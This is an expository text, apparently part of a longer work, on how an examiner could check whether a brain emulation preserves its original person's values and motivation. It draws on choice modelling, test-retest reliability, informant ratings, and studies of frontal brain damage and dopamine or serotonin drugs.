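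The count should be compared with chance and with her own consistency. If she approved 30 per cent of requests, an emulation that approved 30 per cent at random would agree with her 58 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), or on about 35 files. To measure her consistency, the assistant can have her decide a separate batch of old files again before the scan. If she repeats her decision 85 per cent of the time, a faithful emulation should match her on about 51 of the 60 files. It would match her on fewer than 46 only about 3 per cent of the time, and the random emulation would reach 46 less than 1 per cent of the time.

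Memory is a problem here, as it is with the games and questionnaires, because the emulation can still remember an outcome that has been deleted from a file. An emulation whose original turned down a job in Boston will know that it never lived there, even if it has forgotten the offer. It may also remember that the company collapsed a year later, and so decide with hindsight.

Routine decisions that nobody recalls largely avoid the problem. Few people could say which of 40 charity appeals they answered three years ago, or which of two minor complaints they dealt with first. The assistant should check this by asking the original which files in the separate batch she remembers. It should never show her any of the 60 test files, since seeing them again would refresh her memory. It should also remove files that led to a quarrel or a newspaper story.

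This remedy leaves out the decisions that reveal most about a person, such as whom she married or whether she reported a colleague, because those are the ones she remembers best. Routine files can show whether the emulation is as generous to tenants in arrears as she was and makes the same exceptions, but not whether it would make the same sacrifice for a friend. Recent files are better than old ones because her values may have changed since she decided the older cases.

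### Asking people who know the person

Friends and relatives have watched the original for years, so their opinions do not depend on her self-image. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's ratings of their own values with another person's ratings of those values. The median correlation was 0.47 for the four broad groups of values, close to the 0.51 for personality traits. Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, found that informants' ratings were as stable over three years as self-ratings, both in how a person ranked among others on each value and in how her own values were ordered.

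A correlation of 0.47 allows for a lot of disagreement, so the examiner should compare each friend's rating of the emulation with the same friend's earlier rating of the original. Several friends should give ratings before the scan, and they should rate the emulation only after some weeks of contact with it, because otherwise they will mostly be describing the woman they remember.

Hope and suspicion can both bias these ratings. A widower who longs for his wife may recognise her in every reply, while a son who finds the project grotesque may not recognise her at all. People can be suspicious even when little is at stake. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with somebody they knew or with an AI imitation of that person. They accepted the real person as human in only 70.5 per cent of the conversations, and the best imitation in 44.4 per cent.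 An emulation that convinced its friends 70 per cent of the time would therefore be doing as well as a living person. None of the judges was bereaved, so the experiment did not measure the effect of hope.

Blind judging reduces both problems. Guo and colleagues had seven acquaintances of the volunteer rank shuffled answers to each question, only one of which was the volunteer's own. The acquaintances put the real answer first more often than any imitation, whereas five strangers preferred some of the imitations. For an emulation, the original could answer a set of questions before the scan and seal the answers. Friends would later see them mixed with the emulation's answers and with some from a person of similar age and background. In some trials, every answer should come from the original. If a judge still calls one a fake, the examiner can allow for that judge's habitual suspicion.

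Even blind judges may go by style, which is the weakness of the personalised Turing test. In 30 rounds of Wellyanto and colleagues' game, a player chatted with two friends, one of whom was pretending to be the other. Players picked the right friend in 17 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing, and those who were wrong were 72 per cent confident on average. Afterwards they talked mostly about word choice, typing habits, diligence and sociability, and rarely about values. The examiner could therefore show friends decisions without the prose, such as two lists of who did and didn't receive grants, and ask which list is hers.

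### Consent and other people's privacy

The original can agree to the use of her records, but other people wrote much of what is in them. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used involved 2,949 other people, and its owner had sent only 39 per cent of the messages. The researchers removed names and sensitive conversations, and destroyed the messages when the study ended. Shi and colleagues went further and left out messages from anyone who had not consented.

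Wellyanto and colleagues cite the principle of contextual integrity, which holds that sending a message under the norms of a private conversation is not consent to its use elsewhere. They think the exemption in European data protection law for people who handle their own correspondence at home is unlikely to cover a research project. Files from work raise similar problems because they belong to the employer and describe clients who expected confidentiality.

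The emulation will presumably remember the people mentioned in the records anyway, so the main risk comes from examiners and judges reading about them. Those people's secrets may also have to be kept safe for decades, until there is an emulation to test. It would be better to extract the test items and totals soon after collecting the records, change the names of clients and acquaintances, and delete the rest. If an item depends on a particular person, such as her brother, the original can ask for that person's permission before the scan.

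## Separating changed preferences from random error in choices

Suppose the original takes the later, larger sum in 78 per cent of choices of a certain kind, and her emulation does so in 56 per cent. The emulation may have become less patient, which would be a motivational error. Or it may be just as patient but choose more erratically, because it misreads the sums or loses track of the question. Someone who picks between two options at random picks each half the time, so extra noise moves any percentage towards 50, which in this case would look exactly like impatience.

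### Taste and noise in one formula

Researchers separate the two with a logistic choice rule:

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(V_later − V_now)))

P(later) is the probability of choosing to wait. V_now is the immediate sum, and V_later is what the delayed sum is worth to the person today, calculated from her discount rate k with the hyperbolic formula. The new number, β, measures consistency. If β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option, and if it is large, she almost always takes the one she values more.

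To someone with a k of 0.010, $100 in 60 days is worth $62.50 today. If her β is 0.10, she will choose the delayed $100 over $50 now 78 per cent of the time. The table compares her with two faulty emulations.

| | k | β | Waits 60 days for $100 | Waits 200 days for $100 | Takes $55 today over $85 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.010 | 0.10 | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| Noisier emulation | 0.010 | 0.02 | 56% | 42% | 35% |
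| More impatient emulation | 0.015 | 0.10 | 57% | 8% | 5% |

The examiner can separate the two faults with the 200-day choice, but not with the 60-day choice, however often it is repeated. In 20 choices like the 200-day one, the noisier emulation would have a 96 per cent chance of waiting at least five times, and the more impatient one would have a chance of less than 2 per cent.

Noise and impatience change the answers in different ways. Under the rule, the logarithm of the odds of waiting equals β times the difference in value. Cutting β to a fifth cuts that logarithm to a fifth on every question, so every probability of waiting moves towards 50 per cent. The wait at which $100 later is worth $50 now stays at 100 days. Raising k to 0.015 shortens that wait to 67 days and makes waiting less likely on every question with a delayed payment. A battery therefore needs questions on both sides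 of the original's point of indifference. The last column doesn't depend on patience, since neither payment is delayed.

The size of β depends on the sums. If both sums were ten times larger, the difference in value would be $125, and under the rule the original would almost always wait. People probably don't become that much more consistent when the stakes rise, so the examiner should compare β only between records that use the same sums.

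Some models include two kinds of random error. *Waiting for it*, a study of anorexia risk and patience, uses one number for random responses and another for how sharply a person distinguishes two values. Someone who presses a random key on one question in ten will make mistakes even on the easiest choices, a pattern that suggests lapses of attention. Poor comparison of values causes mistakes mostly when the two options are close in value.

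A low β can also reflect a changed preference. Dividing the value of every sum of money by five has the same effect in the formula as dividing β by five, so an emulation that had stopped caring much about money would look like one that chose more randomly. For this reason, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, group parameters that scale value with parameters like β. Tasks with right answers can help distinguish the two explanations. In one task used by Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people judge which of two clusters contains more coins. If the emulation does this as well as the original person but chooses erratically between sums of money, it may have lost interest in the money.

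### Why errors can look like boldness

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. People with lower ability make more errors, and in most risk tasks, random errors look like a taste for risk. This bias produced the apparent links in earlier studies. A similar bias may explain Frey and colleagues' finding that people who are good with numbers take slightly more risks.

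The lottery list that offers a choice between an even chance of $100 and each of nine sure sums, from $10 to $90, shows how the bias arises. If the original switches to the sure sum at $40, she takes the gamble in three rows. Someone answering at random takes it in 4.5 rows on average, and so looks more willing to take risks than the original is. Most people are somewhat averse to risk, so random errors on this kind of list make most people look bolder than they are.

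If the list stopped at $50, the original would still gamble in three rows, but random answers would average 2.5 gambles and look more cautious. An examiner could include both lists, because a real increase in boldness would raise the number of gambles on both, while extra noise would raise it on the long list and lower it on the short one.

The meta-analysis compared living people of different abilities, whereas a copying fault could damage an emulation's reasoning and motivation together. An emulation that does poorly at arithmetic may therefore also have a changed taste for risk.

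### Checks that need no fitted model

Some answers contradict each other whatever a person's tastes are. Anyone who would wait 200 days for $100 should also wait 60 days for it. Given the figures in the first table, the original and the more impatient emulation would each break this rule on 3 to 4 per cent of such pairs of questions, and the noisier emulation would break it on 18 per cent.

Transitivity is a similar check. If a woman prefers famine relief to a hospital and the hospital to an opera house, she should prefer famine relief to the opera house. If she picks the opera house instead, her three choices form a circle. Ten charities give 45 pairs to choose between and 120 groups of three. Someone choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of the groups, or 30 on average. If she produced 4 circles and her emulation produces 20, its choices are less coherent than hers, whichever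 charities it now favours.

Revealed-preference indices extend the idea to divisions of money. Suppose the original twice divides $50 between a charity and her brother. The first time, the examiner doubles whatever she gives the charity. She gives the charity $10, which becomes $20, and her brother $40. The second time, the examiner doubles her brother's share instead. She gives the charity $40 and her brother $10, which becomes $20.

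These choices conflict. In the first round, she could have produced the second outcome for $40, with $10 left over, so she seems to prefer the first. In the second round, she could have produced the first outcome for $40, so she seems to prefer the second. The Afriat index is the largest share of each budget that an examiner can count without finding a conflict. Here it is 0.8, because the conflict disappears if only $40 of each $50 budget counts. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The Houtman–Maks index counts how many choices the examiner would have to discard to make the rest consistent.

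These indices measure only coherence. An emulation that gave everything to the brother in every round would score a perfect 1, even if the original had favoured the charity. With some sets of budgets, even random choices rarely conflict, so the examiner should first check how simulated random choosers score.

### A flaw in the standard rule for gambles

Economists often apply the logistic rule to gambles by replacing V with expected utility, which is how much a person values the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is a random utility model, which adds random error to the value of each option. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2018), Apesteguia and Ballester proved that under such models, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to choose the riskier gamble.

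Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of paying $60 and a payout of $1 otherwise. They use a common utility formula in which a sum m is worth m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), and a higher ω means more risk aversion. Anyone with an ω above 0.19 prefers the sure $5. The middle column of the table applies the logistic rule with a β of 1.

| Risk aversion (ω) | Chance of taking the gamble, with error in the values | Chance of taking the gamble, with error in ω |
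|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | under 1% |

Beyond an ω of about 0.75, the model predicts that more cautious people take the gamble more often. As ω grows, the formula brings the utilities of all these sums closer together, while the random error stays the same size and eventually outweighs the differences between them. If a copying fault raised an emulation's ω from 0.5 to 1.2, the model would still predict that it takes the gamble 25 per cent of the time, so an examiner using this gamble could not detect the change.

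Apesteguia and Ballester's alternative is the random parameter model, which treats the error as random variation in the preference itself. A person's ω varies from one choice to the next, and she takes the gamble whenever it is below 0.19. The chance that she takes the gamble always falls as her average ω rises. The last column assumes that ω varies with an SD of about 0.45.

The choice of model affects estimates from real data. For 253 people in an earlier experiment, the standard model gave an average ω of 0.66 and the alternative gave 0.75. Among the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. An examiner who used the standard model would therefore tend to underestimate how much an already cautious emulation's preferences had changed.

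This flaw is less of a problem when measuring patience. In a choice between $50 now and $100 later, a higher discount rate (k) lowers the value of the $100 but not the $50, so the chance of waiting always falls. The flaw can appear when both payments are in the future, but usually only at unrealistically high discount rates. The two models gave almost identical estimates of impatience, 0.27 and 0.26 a year.

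Crosetto (2025), in *Eliciting risk attitudes*, a lecture on measuring risk-taking, advises against random utility models altogether. Some researchers still support them, and a published comment on Apesteguia and Ballester's article is titled *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*. An examiner could fit both models to the gambles and distrust any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

### Fitting several sessions together

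Thirty choices give only a rough estimate of two parameters, so researchers often use hierarchical models, which pull noisy estimates towards the group average. Schurr and colleagues' version adds a level for each person, assuming that each session's k comes from a bell curve around that person's own average. It therefore also pulls an unusual session's estimate towards those from the person's other sessions, most strongly when the answers contain little information.

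*Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, which recommends joint models for other purposes, explains that they pull a person's sessions towards a common mean. This makes sense for repeated sessions with a living person. It is dangerous if the examiner enters the emulation as one more session of the original, because the model then assumes that the two share a mean, which is what the examiner wants to test. If the real variation between a person's sessions has half the SD of the estimation error, a joint model will shrink the gap between any two sessions by 80 per cent, so a difference of two SDs between the original and the emulation would come out as 0.4 SDs.

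Joint fitting also gives higher correlations, which are unsuitable for setting a threshold for separately fitted scores. Pike and colleagues retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability of the parameters was 0.43 when they fitted each session separately and 0.64 when they estimated the correlation inside a model of both sessions. An examiner who used the higher figure with separately fitted scores would wrongly flag about 12 per cent of faithful emulations instead of 5.

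Pike and colleagues argue that joint models don't create false stability, because the models did not make every parameter more reliable. In one task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero with or without joint modeling.

*Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* gives a formula that connects the two:

test-retest correlation = correlation between true values × (correlation between true and estimated values)²

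If the estimates from two sessions correlate at 0.30 and the true values at 0.74, each session's estimates correlate with that session's true values at about 0.64. Most of the unreliability then comes from imprecise estimates within each session, and adding questions would help. If the true values correlated at only 0.35, the original's tastes would be changing from day to day, and she would need more sessions.

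### How steady fitted parameters are

Schurr and colleagues collected the longest record, in which 90 people did seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. In one task, people made 27 choices between money now and money later. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 for k, which measures how steeply a person discounts later money, and 0.91 for β, which measures how consistently they choose. Consistency was therefore nearly as stable as patience. The two parameters of a lottery task had correlations of 0.95 and 0.90.

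These figures are much higher than the 0.67 that Gelino and colleagues found for discounting, and the fitting method probably explains much of the gap. When Schurr and colleagues removed the part of the model that groups sessions by person, every correlation fell, most to below 0.5. An examiner who took 0.93 at face value would expect to detect a shift as small as 0.73 SDs from one session each with the person and the emulation, compared with 1.59 SDs at a correlation of 0.67.

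The lottery figures also leave out a third of the participants, who chose the safer ticket more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could not fit their choices together with everyone else's. If the original person is that cautious, the examiner should offer her gambles attractive enough that she sometimes accepts.

Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 49 healthy young adults twice, two weeks apart. In a task lasting about 15 minutes, they used 90 practice choices to find the point at which each person was indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount, then offered 120 more choices near that point. They fitted the data from the two sessions separately to avoid inflating the reliability estimates. Reliability was between 0.60 and 0.75 for risk aversion and above 0.75 for loss aversion,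 the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

That is far better than the average of 0.25 for behavioural risk tasks, though it comes from one small study. A baseline could use the same approach if the original has time. As with adaptive questions about patience, the emulation should then get the same gambles that were chosen for the original.

Practice and mood affect the parameters too. Over the 12 weeks of Schurr and colleagues' study, people's choices about delayed money became more consistent and somewhat more patient. Gelino and colleagues found no average drift in patience, perhaps because few of their studies tested people so often. Schurr's participants also chose less consistently in weeks when they were in a better mood, so a contented emulation might choose slightly less consistently than an anxious original.

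In a learning task described in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's fitted sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled with practice between the first session and one three days later, then levelled off. So an emulation that remembers the original person's practice should be compared mainly with her later sessions.

Consistency in one task only weakly predicts consistency in another. Pike and colleagues found at best a moderate relationship between β-like parameters from different tasks, about 0.35 even after allowing for measurement error. The original therefore needs a separate baseline for β in each task. If β fell in every task, the most likely cause would be a general cognitive fault or inattention.

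### Finding out which parameter moved

Before the original answers any questions, the examiner should simulate people with known values of k and β, have them answer the planned questions, and fit the model to their answers. If the fitted values don't match the known ones, the questions need changing. This check is called parameter recovery. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, point out that it sets an upper limit on retest reliability, because simulated people don't change between sessions.

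A high correlation between known and fitted values isn't enough here. The examiner should also simulate faults, such as a β reduced to a fifth of its original value, and check that they don't change the fitted k. Noisy choosers need particular attention because their answers reveal less about their tastes, so estimates of k will be less precise for a noisy emulation than for a consistent original. Crosetto's simulations of risk tasks include a useful extra test, in which 10 per cent of the simulated people answer completely at random.

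After the emulation takes the battery, the examiner fits its record and the original's separately, using the same assumptions about the general population. Fitting the logarithm of the discount rate k is better than fitting k itself, because discount rates differ between people by factors of hundreds. The examiner then compares four explanations of the emulation's answers: nothing changed, only k changed, only β changed, or both changed.

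Suppose the original's parameters are known exactly, and the emulation answers 20 questions like the 60-day choice and 20 like the 200-day choice. It chooses to wait 11 times on the first kind and eight times on the second. The noisier emulation in the first table would be about 3,300 times as likely to produce this record as the more impatient one, and about 340 times as likely as an unchanged copy. In practice, the examiner would use software to fit k and β under each explanation, and would penalise the explanation in which both changed, because an extra free parameter always improves the fit.

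Standard statistical cut-offs would be too strict for comparing the emulation with the original person, because a living person's parameters also shift slightly between sessions. The examiner can run the same analysis on pairs of the original's baseline sessions to see how often it reports a change that is only ordinary variation. Ten baseline sessions give 45 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they provide less information than 45 independent comparisons.

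As a final check, an examiner could test how well the original person's parameters predict the emulation's choices. Mkrtchian and colleagues found that parameters from a person's first session predicted that person's choices two weeks later better than other people's parameters did. The examiner could make the same comparison using the parameters of the original and of a few hundred strangers. If many of the strangers' parameters predict the emulation's choices better than the original's do, and β is nearly the same, the emulation's tastes have probably changed.

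## Checking that the battery detects damage to motivation

After damage to the front of his brain, a patient known as EVR could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still could not choose. Against the advice of family and friends, he put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. Yet *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of patients with similar injuries, reports that his basic intellectual abilities seemed intact. An emulation with EVR's problem could pass tests of memory and reasoning, so the value battery would have to detect the problem.

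No emulation exists, but the battery can be tested on living people whose desires have been changed by injury, disease or drugs while their thinking is largely intact. If these people give ordinary answers, ordinary answers from an emulation would be weak evidence that copying preserved the person's motives.

### Dilemmas after frontal damage

Much of this evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six such patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere. Everyone judged 50 short stories. In 13 of them, a distressing act, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, would serve a greater good. The patients' odds of approving these acts were 4.7 times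 those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the people with damage elsewhere.

The patients still objected to wrongdoing. They rejected the acts in all eight other stories, which were equally distressing but had no such justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the work of raising it.

Their thinking was mostly intact. IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and three of the six had no abnormal score on any of the cognitive tests. Two scored low on memory, and one on tests of flexible thinking and self-control. Using interviews and reports from relatives, a psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and judged five of the six severely impaired on all three.

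A fault this large would probably be visible in one person. Suppose the original approves eight of 20 hard dilemmas, and a copying fault multiplies the odds of approval by 4.7. The emulation would then approve about 15. If it kept the original's eight approvals as reliably as an ordinary person keeps their own, it would reach the alarm threshold of seven reversals about 95 per cent of the time. But the 4.7 is a very rough estimate from six patients, whose difference from the healthy group was only just significant. If the fault only doubled the odds, the emulation would reach the threshold about one time in three.

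Messimeris and colleagues regard the effect on dilemmas as well established, although later studies also found it for indirect harm, where Koenigs and colleagues had found no difference. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites similar findings in people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobes and often blunts empathy. These patients are a less clean test because the dementia can also impair planning and judgment.

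### Unfair offers and other games

The evidence from the ultimatum game is harder to interpret. In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients respond to 22 proposers, each splitting $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did, which Koenigs and Tranel attributed to poor control of emotion.

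Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, found that the result depends on how the money is presented. Their seven patients also refused more unfair offers than other people did when the sum was shown on a screen and paid later. When the proposer handed over the cash in an envelope with each offer, the patients accepted as often as other people. Uncontrolled anger should have increased refusals in both versions, so a weaker pull of abstract, future money seems the better explanation. If so, an examiner should keep the sums on a screen, because visible cash could hide the deficit.

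Moretti and colleagues also had people respond to offers that a computer generated at random. Healthy people responded differently to unfair offers from a computer than to unfair offers from a person, but the patients did not. An examiner could check for this difference in an emulation. If the original refuses €2 from a person but accepts it from a computer, and her emulation refuses both, the emulation may no longer care who made the offer.

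However, Messimeris and colleagues describe a recent study in which patients with this damage accepted more unfair offers than other people. The game also has no retest figures over weeks or months, so nobody knows how much one person's refusals would have to change to indicate damage. For now, a shift in either direction is only a reason to investigate.

In other games, the patients gave less to strangers and returned less money to people who had trusted them. But in one study of a public goods game, they were more likely to cooperate. An examiner who averaged all the games into one generosity score might therefore see no change.

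Comparing a person's choices in two roles looks more promising. Healthy people playing the ultimatum game usually offer more as proposers than they would insist on as responders, whereas the patients demanded as much as they offered. Messimeris and colleagues explain that researchers interpret this as a lack of guilt about having more than someone else. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* fitted a model to six patients' choices, with one number for discomfort at having more than the other player and another for discomfort at having less. The examiner could estimate the same two numbers for the original and the emulation.

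Measures of patience and risk-taking detect this kind of damage less reliably. Some studies found that the patients were more impatient or took more risks, and others found no difference. One reason may be that the patients' choices vary more. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients changed their minds more often than others did, but their preferences did not form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Extra choice noise can therefore come from damage to a region that helps people value things, as well as from poor attention or reasoning.

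### One drug experiment worked through

Drug studies have an advantage over injury studies because they can test the same person with and without the change. In *Dopamine, Time, and Impulsivity in Humans*, Pine, Shiner and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a placebo on one day and L-DOPA, which the body turns into the brain chemical dopamine, on another. Each time, the volunteers made 220 choices between sums of money paid after different delays. On the placebo, £150 lost a third of its value to them when it was delayed by about 35 weeks, while on L-DOPA a delay of 15 weeks had the same effect.

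In 20 of the choices, one option was both larger and sooner. The volunteers picked it about 99 per cent of the time on either pill, so they were still paying attention. The drug also didn't change how much they slowed down on difficult choices.

Pine and colleagues list a discount rate for each of 13 volunteers on each pill. One volunteer's placebo figure is anomalous, probably because of inconsistent answers. For the other 12, the comparison goes as follows:

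1. The natural logarithm of the discount rate rose by 0.67 on average, which means that the rate roughly doubled.
2. On the placebo, these logarithms had an SD of 1.14 across the 12 people.
3. The average shift was therefore 0.67 ÷ 1.14, or 0.59 SDs.
4. At the usual test-retest correlation for discounting, 0.67, one session on each side can detect a shift of 1.59 SDs. In logarithms that is 1.59 × 1.14, or 1.81, which is about a sixfold rise in the discount rate.

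Only one of the 12 volunteers changed that much. That volunteer's rate rose twelvefold, and he or she took the earlier sum 163 times, up from 69. The table shows that more sessions would help. Its third column is calculated as if each volunteer's measured rise were the true one.

| Sessions on each side | Smallest rise in discount rate that stands out | Volunteers with a rise that large | Chance of detecting the average rise |
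|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1-fold | 1 of 12 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.5-fold | 2 of 12 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.8-fold | 6 of 12 | 63% |

The effect was clear in the group because averaging over 12 people divides the threshold by √12, to 0.46 SDs. An examiner comparing one original with one emulation can't average over people, so the full threshold applies. The table may somewhat understate the battery's sensitivity, since 220 choices probably measure patience more precisely than the shorter tests behind the correlation of 0.67.

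Larger studies have not confirmed the effect. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* (Petzold, Kienast and colleagues, 2019) tested 87 people and found no average change in patience, risk-taking or loss aversion. *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting* (Smith, Theis and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 76 people, found that L-DOPA made them slightly more patient. The doubling that Pine and colleagues observed is therefore a useful example of a moderate shift, but it isn't a dependable effect of the drug.

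People may also respond to L-DOPA in opposite directions. *Presynaptic dopamine function measured with [18F]fluorodopa and L-DOPA effects on impulsive choice* reports brain scans of 60 of Petzold and colleagues' participants. Those whose scans indicated stronger dopamine function became more impatient on L-DOPA, while those with weaker function became more patient. Smith and colleagues looked for similar differences using indirect indicators of dopamine and found no credible evidence of them. If the differences are real, sizeable changes in individuals can average out to near zero, and group studies would underestimate what a dopamine fault could do to one emulation.

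Two changes can also cancel out within one score. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* reanalysed an experiment with a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, in which the standard analysis had found no effect on patience. Using a more detailed model, it found two opposing effects. On the drug, people gave more weight to the difference between the sums, which favoured waiting, but they also started each decision leaning more towards the immediate option. An unchanged discount rate therefore does not rule out a fault of this kind.

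### Serotonin and moral judgment

For *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. Compared with a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, citalopram made people more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden in emotionally charged dilemmas and less likely to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In an earlier experiment, lowering serotonin led to more refusals.

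Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, report that changes in mood, in the ability to hold back a response or in opinions about which offers were fair did not explain the refusals. That makes a change of motive more plausible. But nearly all of the effect on dilemmas came from people who scored high on empathy, so the same serotonin fault might show up in the answers of one person's emulation but not another's. Even in an empathetic person, one session before the scan and one after emulation can reveal only a shift of about 1.1 SDs or more in concern for moral norms, which would be a large effect for a drug study.

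### Gambling and spending on Parkinson's drugs

Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. This change in what they want can ruin them, so it is important to check that the battery detects it.

*Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review, reports that patients with these compulsions tend to discount delayed food and money more steeply. But in one study, patients with no obvious compulsion also made impulsive financial decisions, whether or not they were on medication. In another, patients with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted erotic pictures more than others did, and were more willing to wait for them if they could then look at them for longer.

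A battery with questions only about money could miss a new craving of this sort. The examiner could add a few choices about things that tempt the original, such as cigarettes, betting or online shopping, and a few about things that tempt many people but not her. The examiner could also compare her bank statements from before the scan with how the emulation spends a small budget afterwards.

*Impulsive choice and response in dopamine agonist-related impulse control behaviors* compared 14 Parkinson's patients who had compulsions with 14 who did not and with 16 healthy people. It tested their patience, working memory and ability to switch attention. Parkinson's disease can itself affect thinking, and the patients without compulsions help to separate its effects from those of the compulsions. With groups of 14, averages have to differ by about 0.8 SDs to be statistically significant, which is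 half the smallest shift that can be detected in a single person with one session before the scan and one after.

### An emulation that never starts anything

Because every task in the battery prompts a choice, an emulation with apathy could get a nearly perfect score. The famine-relief donor's emulation might divide $50 just as she did, then do nothing in its virtual room between sessions.

Tasks in which people work for rewards come closer to measuring drive. Effort-discounting tasks offer a choice between a small reward for little work and a larger reward for more. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* tested people three times and found that average scores on the effort task were about as stable as those on the delay task. People also differed more on the effort task than on the others, which should make individuals easier to tell apart. This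 appears to have been the first study of how stable effort discounting is, so the evidence is thin. The rewards and the work were also hypothetical, and people don't need drive to agree to work they won't have to do.

A better test has people do the work and measures how much harder they try when the reward is larger. Messimeris and colleagues report that ventromedial damage moderately weakened this response in a task that measured the speed of eye movements. Damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, structures deep in the brain, eliminated the response, and a loss that complete should be visible in one person.

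The dull work that earns donations can reveal damage to motivation if the examiner varies the rate of pay. Suppose the original copies 300 strings of letters when each earns one cent for famine relief, and 600 when each earns ten cents, while her emulation copies 500 at either rate. The examiner can learn little from the emulation's total, because it may tire less easily than she did, but its indifference to the rate suggests that the donations no longer motivate it.

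The examiner also has to check that the emulation can work harder. For example, *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making* reports that the drugs given changed neither each person's strongest grip nor how demanding each level of effort felt. For an emulation, a one-minute test of copying as fast as possible would be a similar check.

Even these tasks begin with an instruction, so the battery also needs a period without any. Before the scan, the original could spend an hour alone in a room with books, a phone, a piano and a window onto a garden, having agreed to be filmed. The examiner would count the activities she starts. The emulation would later spend an hour in a virtual copy of the room.

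No retest correlation is available for this procedure, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long to watch. If she starts six activities an hour on average, at random moments, an hour with none would happen by chance about once in 400 hours. If she starts only one an hour, more than a third of her hours would be empty, and only a run of six empty hours would be equally unlikely. A partial loss of drive is harder to detect. With five hours of observation before the scan and five after, a fall from 30 activities to 15 would be barely distinguishable from chance. Real days probably vary more than this, so several separate hours before the scan are much better than one long afternoon.

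Questions about money are also a poor test of wants that depend on the state of the body. Most people lose interest in a food once they have eaten plenty of it. Messimeris and colleagues describe patients with ventromedial damage who kept choosing pictures or other cues linked to a food after eating their fill of it. The original could choose between two snacks before and after eating one. Her emulation could do the same if its virtual body can be full.

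### Whether cognitive tests can rule out a cognitive cause

Cognitive faults can change moral and economic choices too. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others. Ventromedial damage has the opposite effect. If an emulation with a poor memory has become more reluctant to sacrifice anyone, the memory fault could explain the change, but it is unlikely to explain greater willingness.

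In the ultimatum game, a cognitive fault and a motivational one can both make a person refuse more offers. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people with weaker self-control on a button-pressing task refused more unequal offers, and an experiment that gave people a second mental task at the same time supported the link. Weak self-control might also explain the refusals of Moretti and colleagues' patients, who made more errors than other people on the Stroop test, but a general loss of control does not easily explain why they accepted a normal number of offers when they could see the cash.

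Separate cognitive tests can therefore make a cognitive cause less likely, but they can't rule it out. An emulation with a small fault could still score normally, because one Stroop session before the scan and one after can't detect a change below about 58 milliseconds. Practice could also hide a slight slowing if the emulation remembers practising. In the study of dopamine and acetylcholine, people joined up numbered dots faster after the first session.

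Checks inside the value tasks are often more informative, because they require the same reading and attention as the other questions. Examples are the choices with an obviously better option in Pine and colleagues' experiment and the easy dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues' patients judged normally. An emulation that gets all of these right and differs from its original only on the hard questions probably understood what it was reading.

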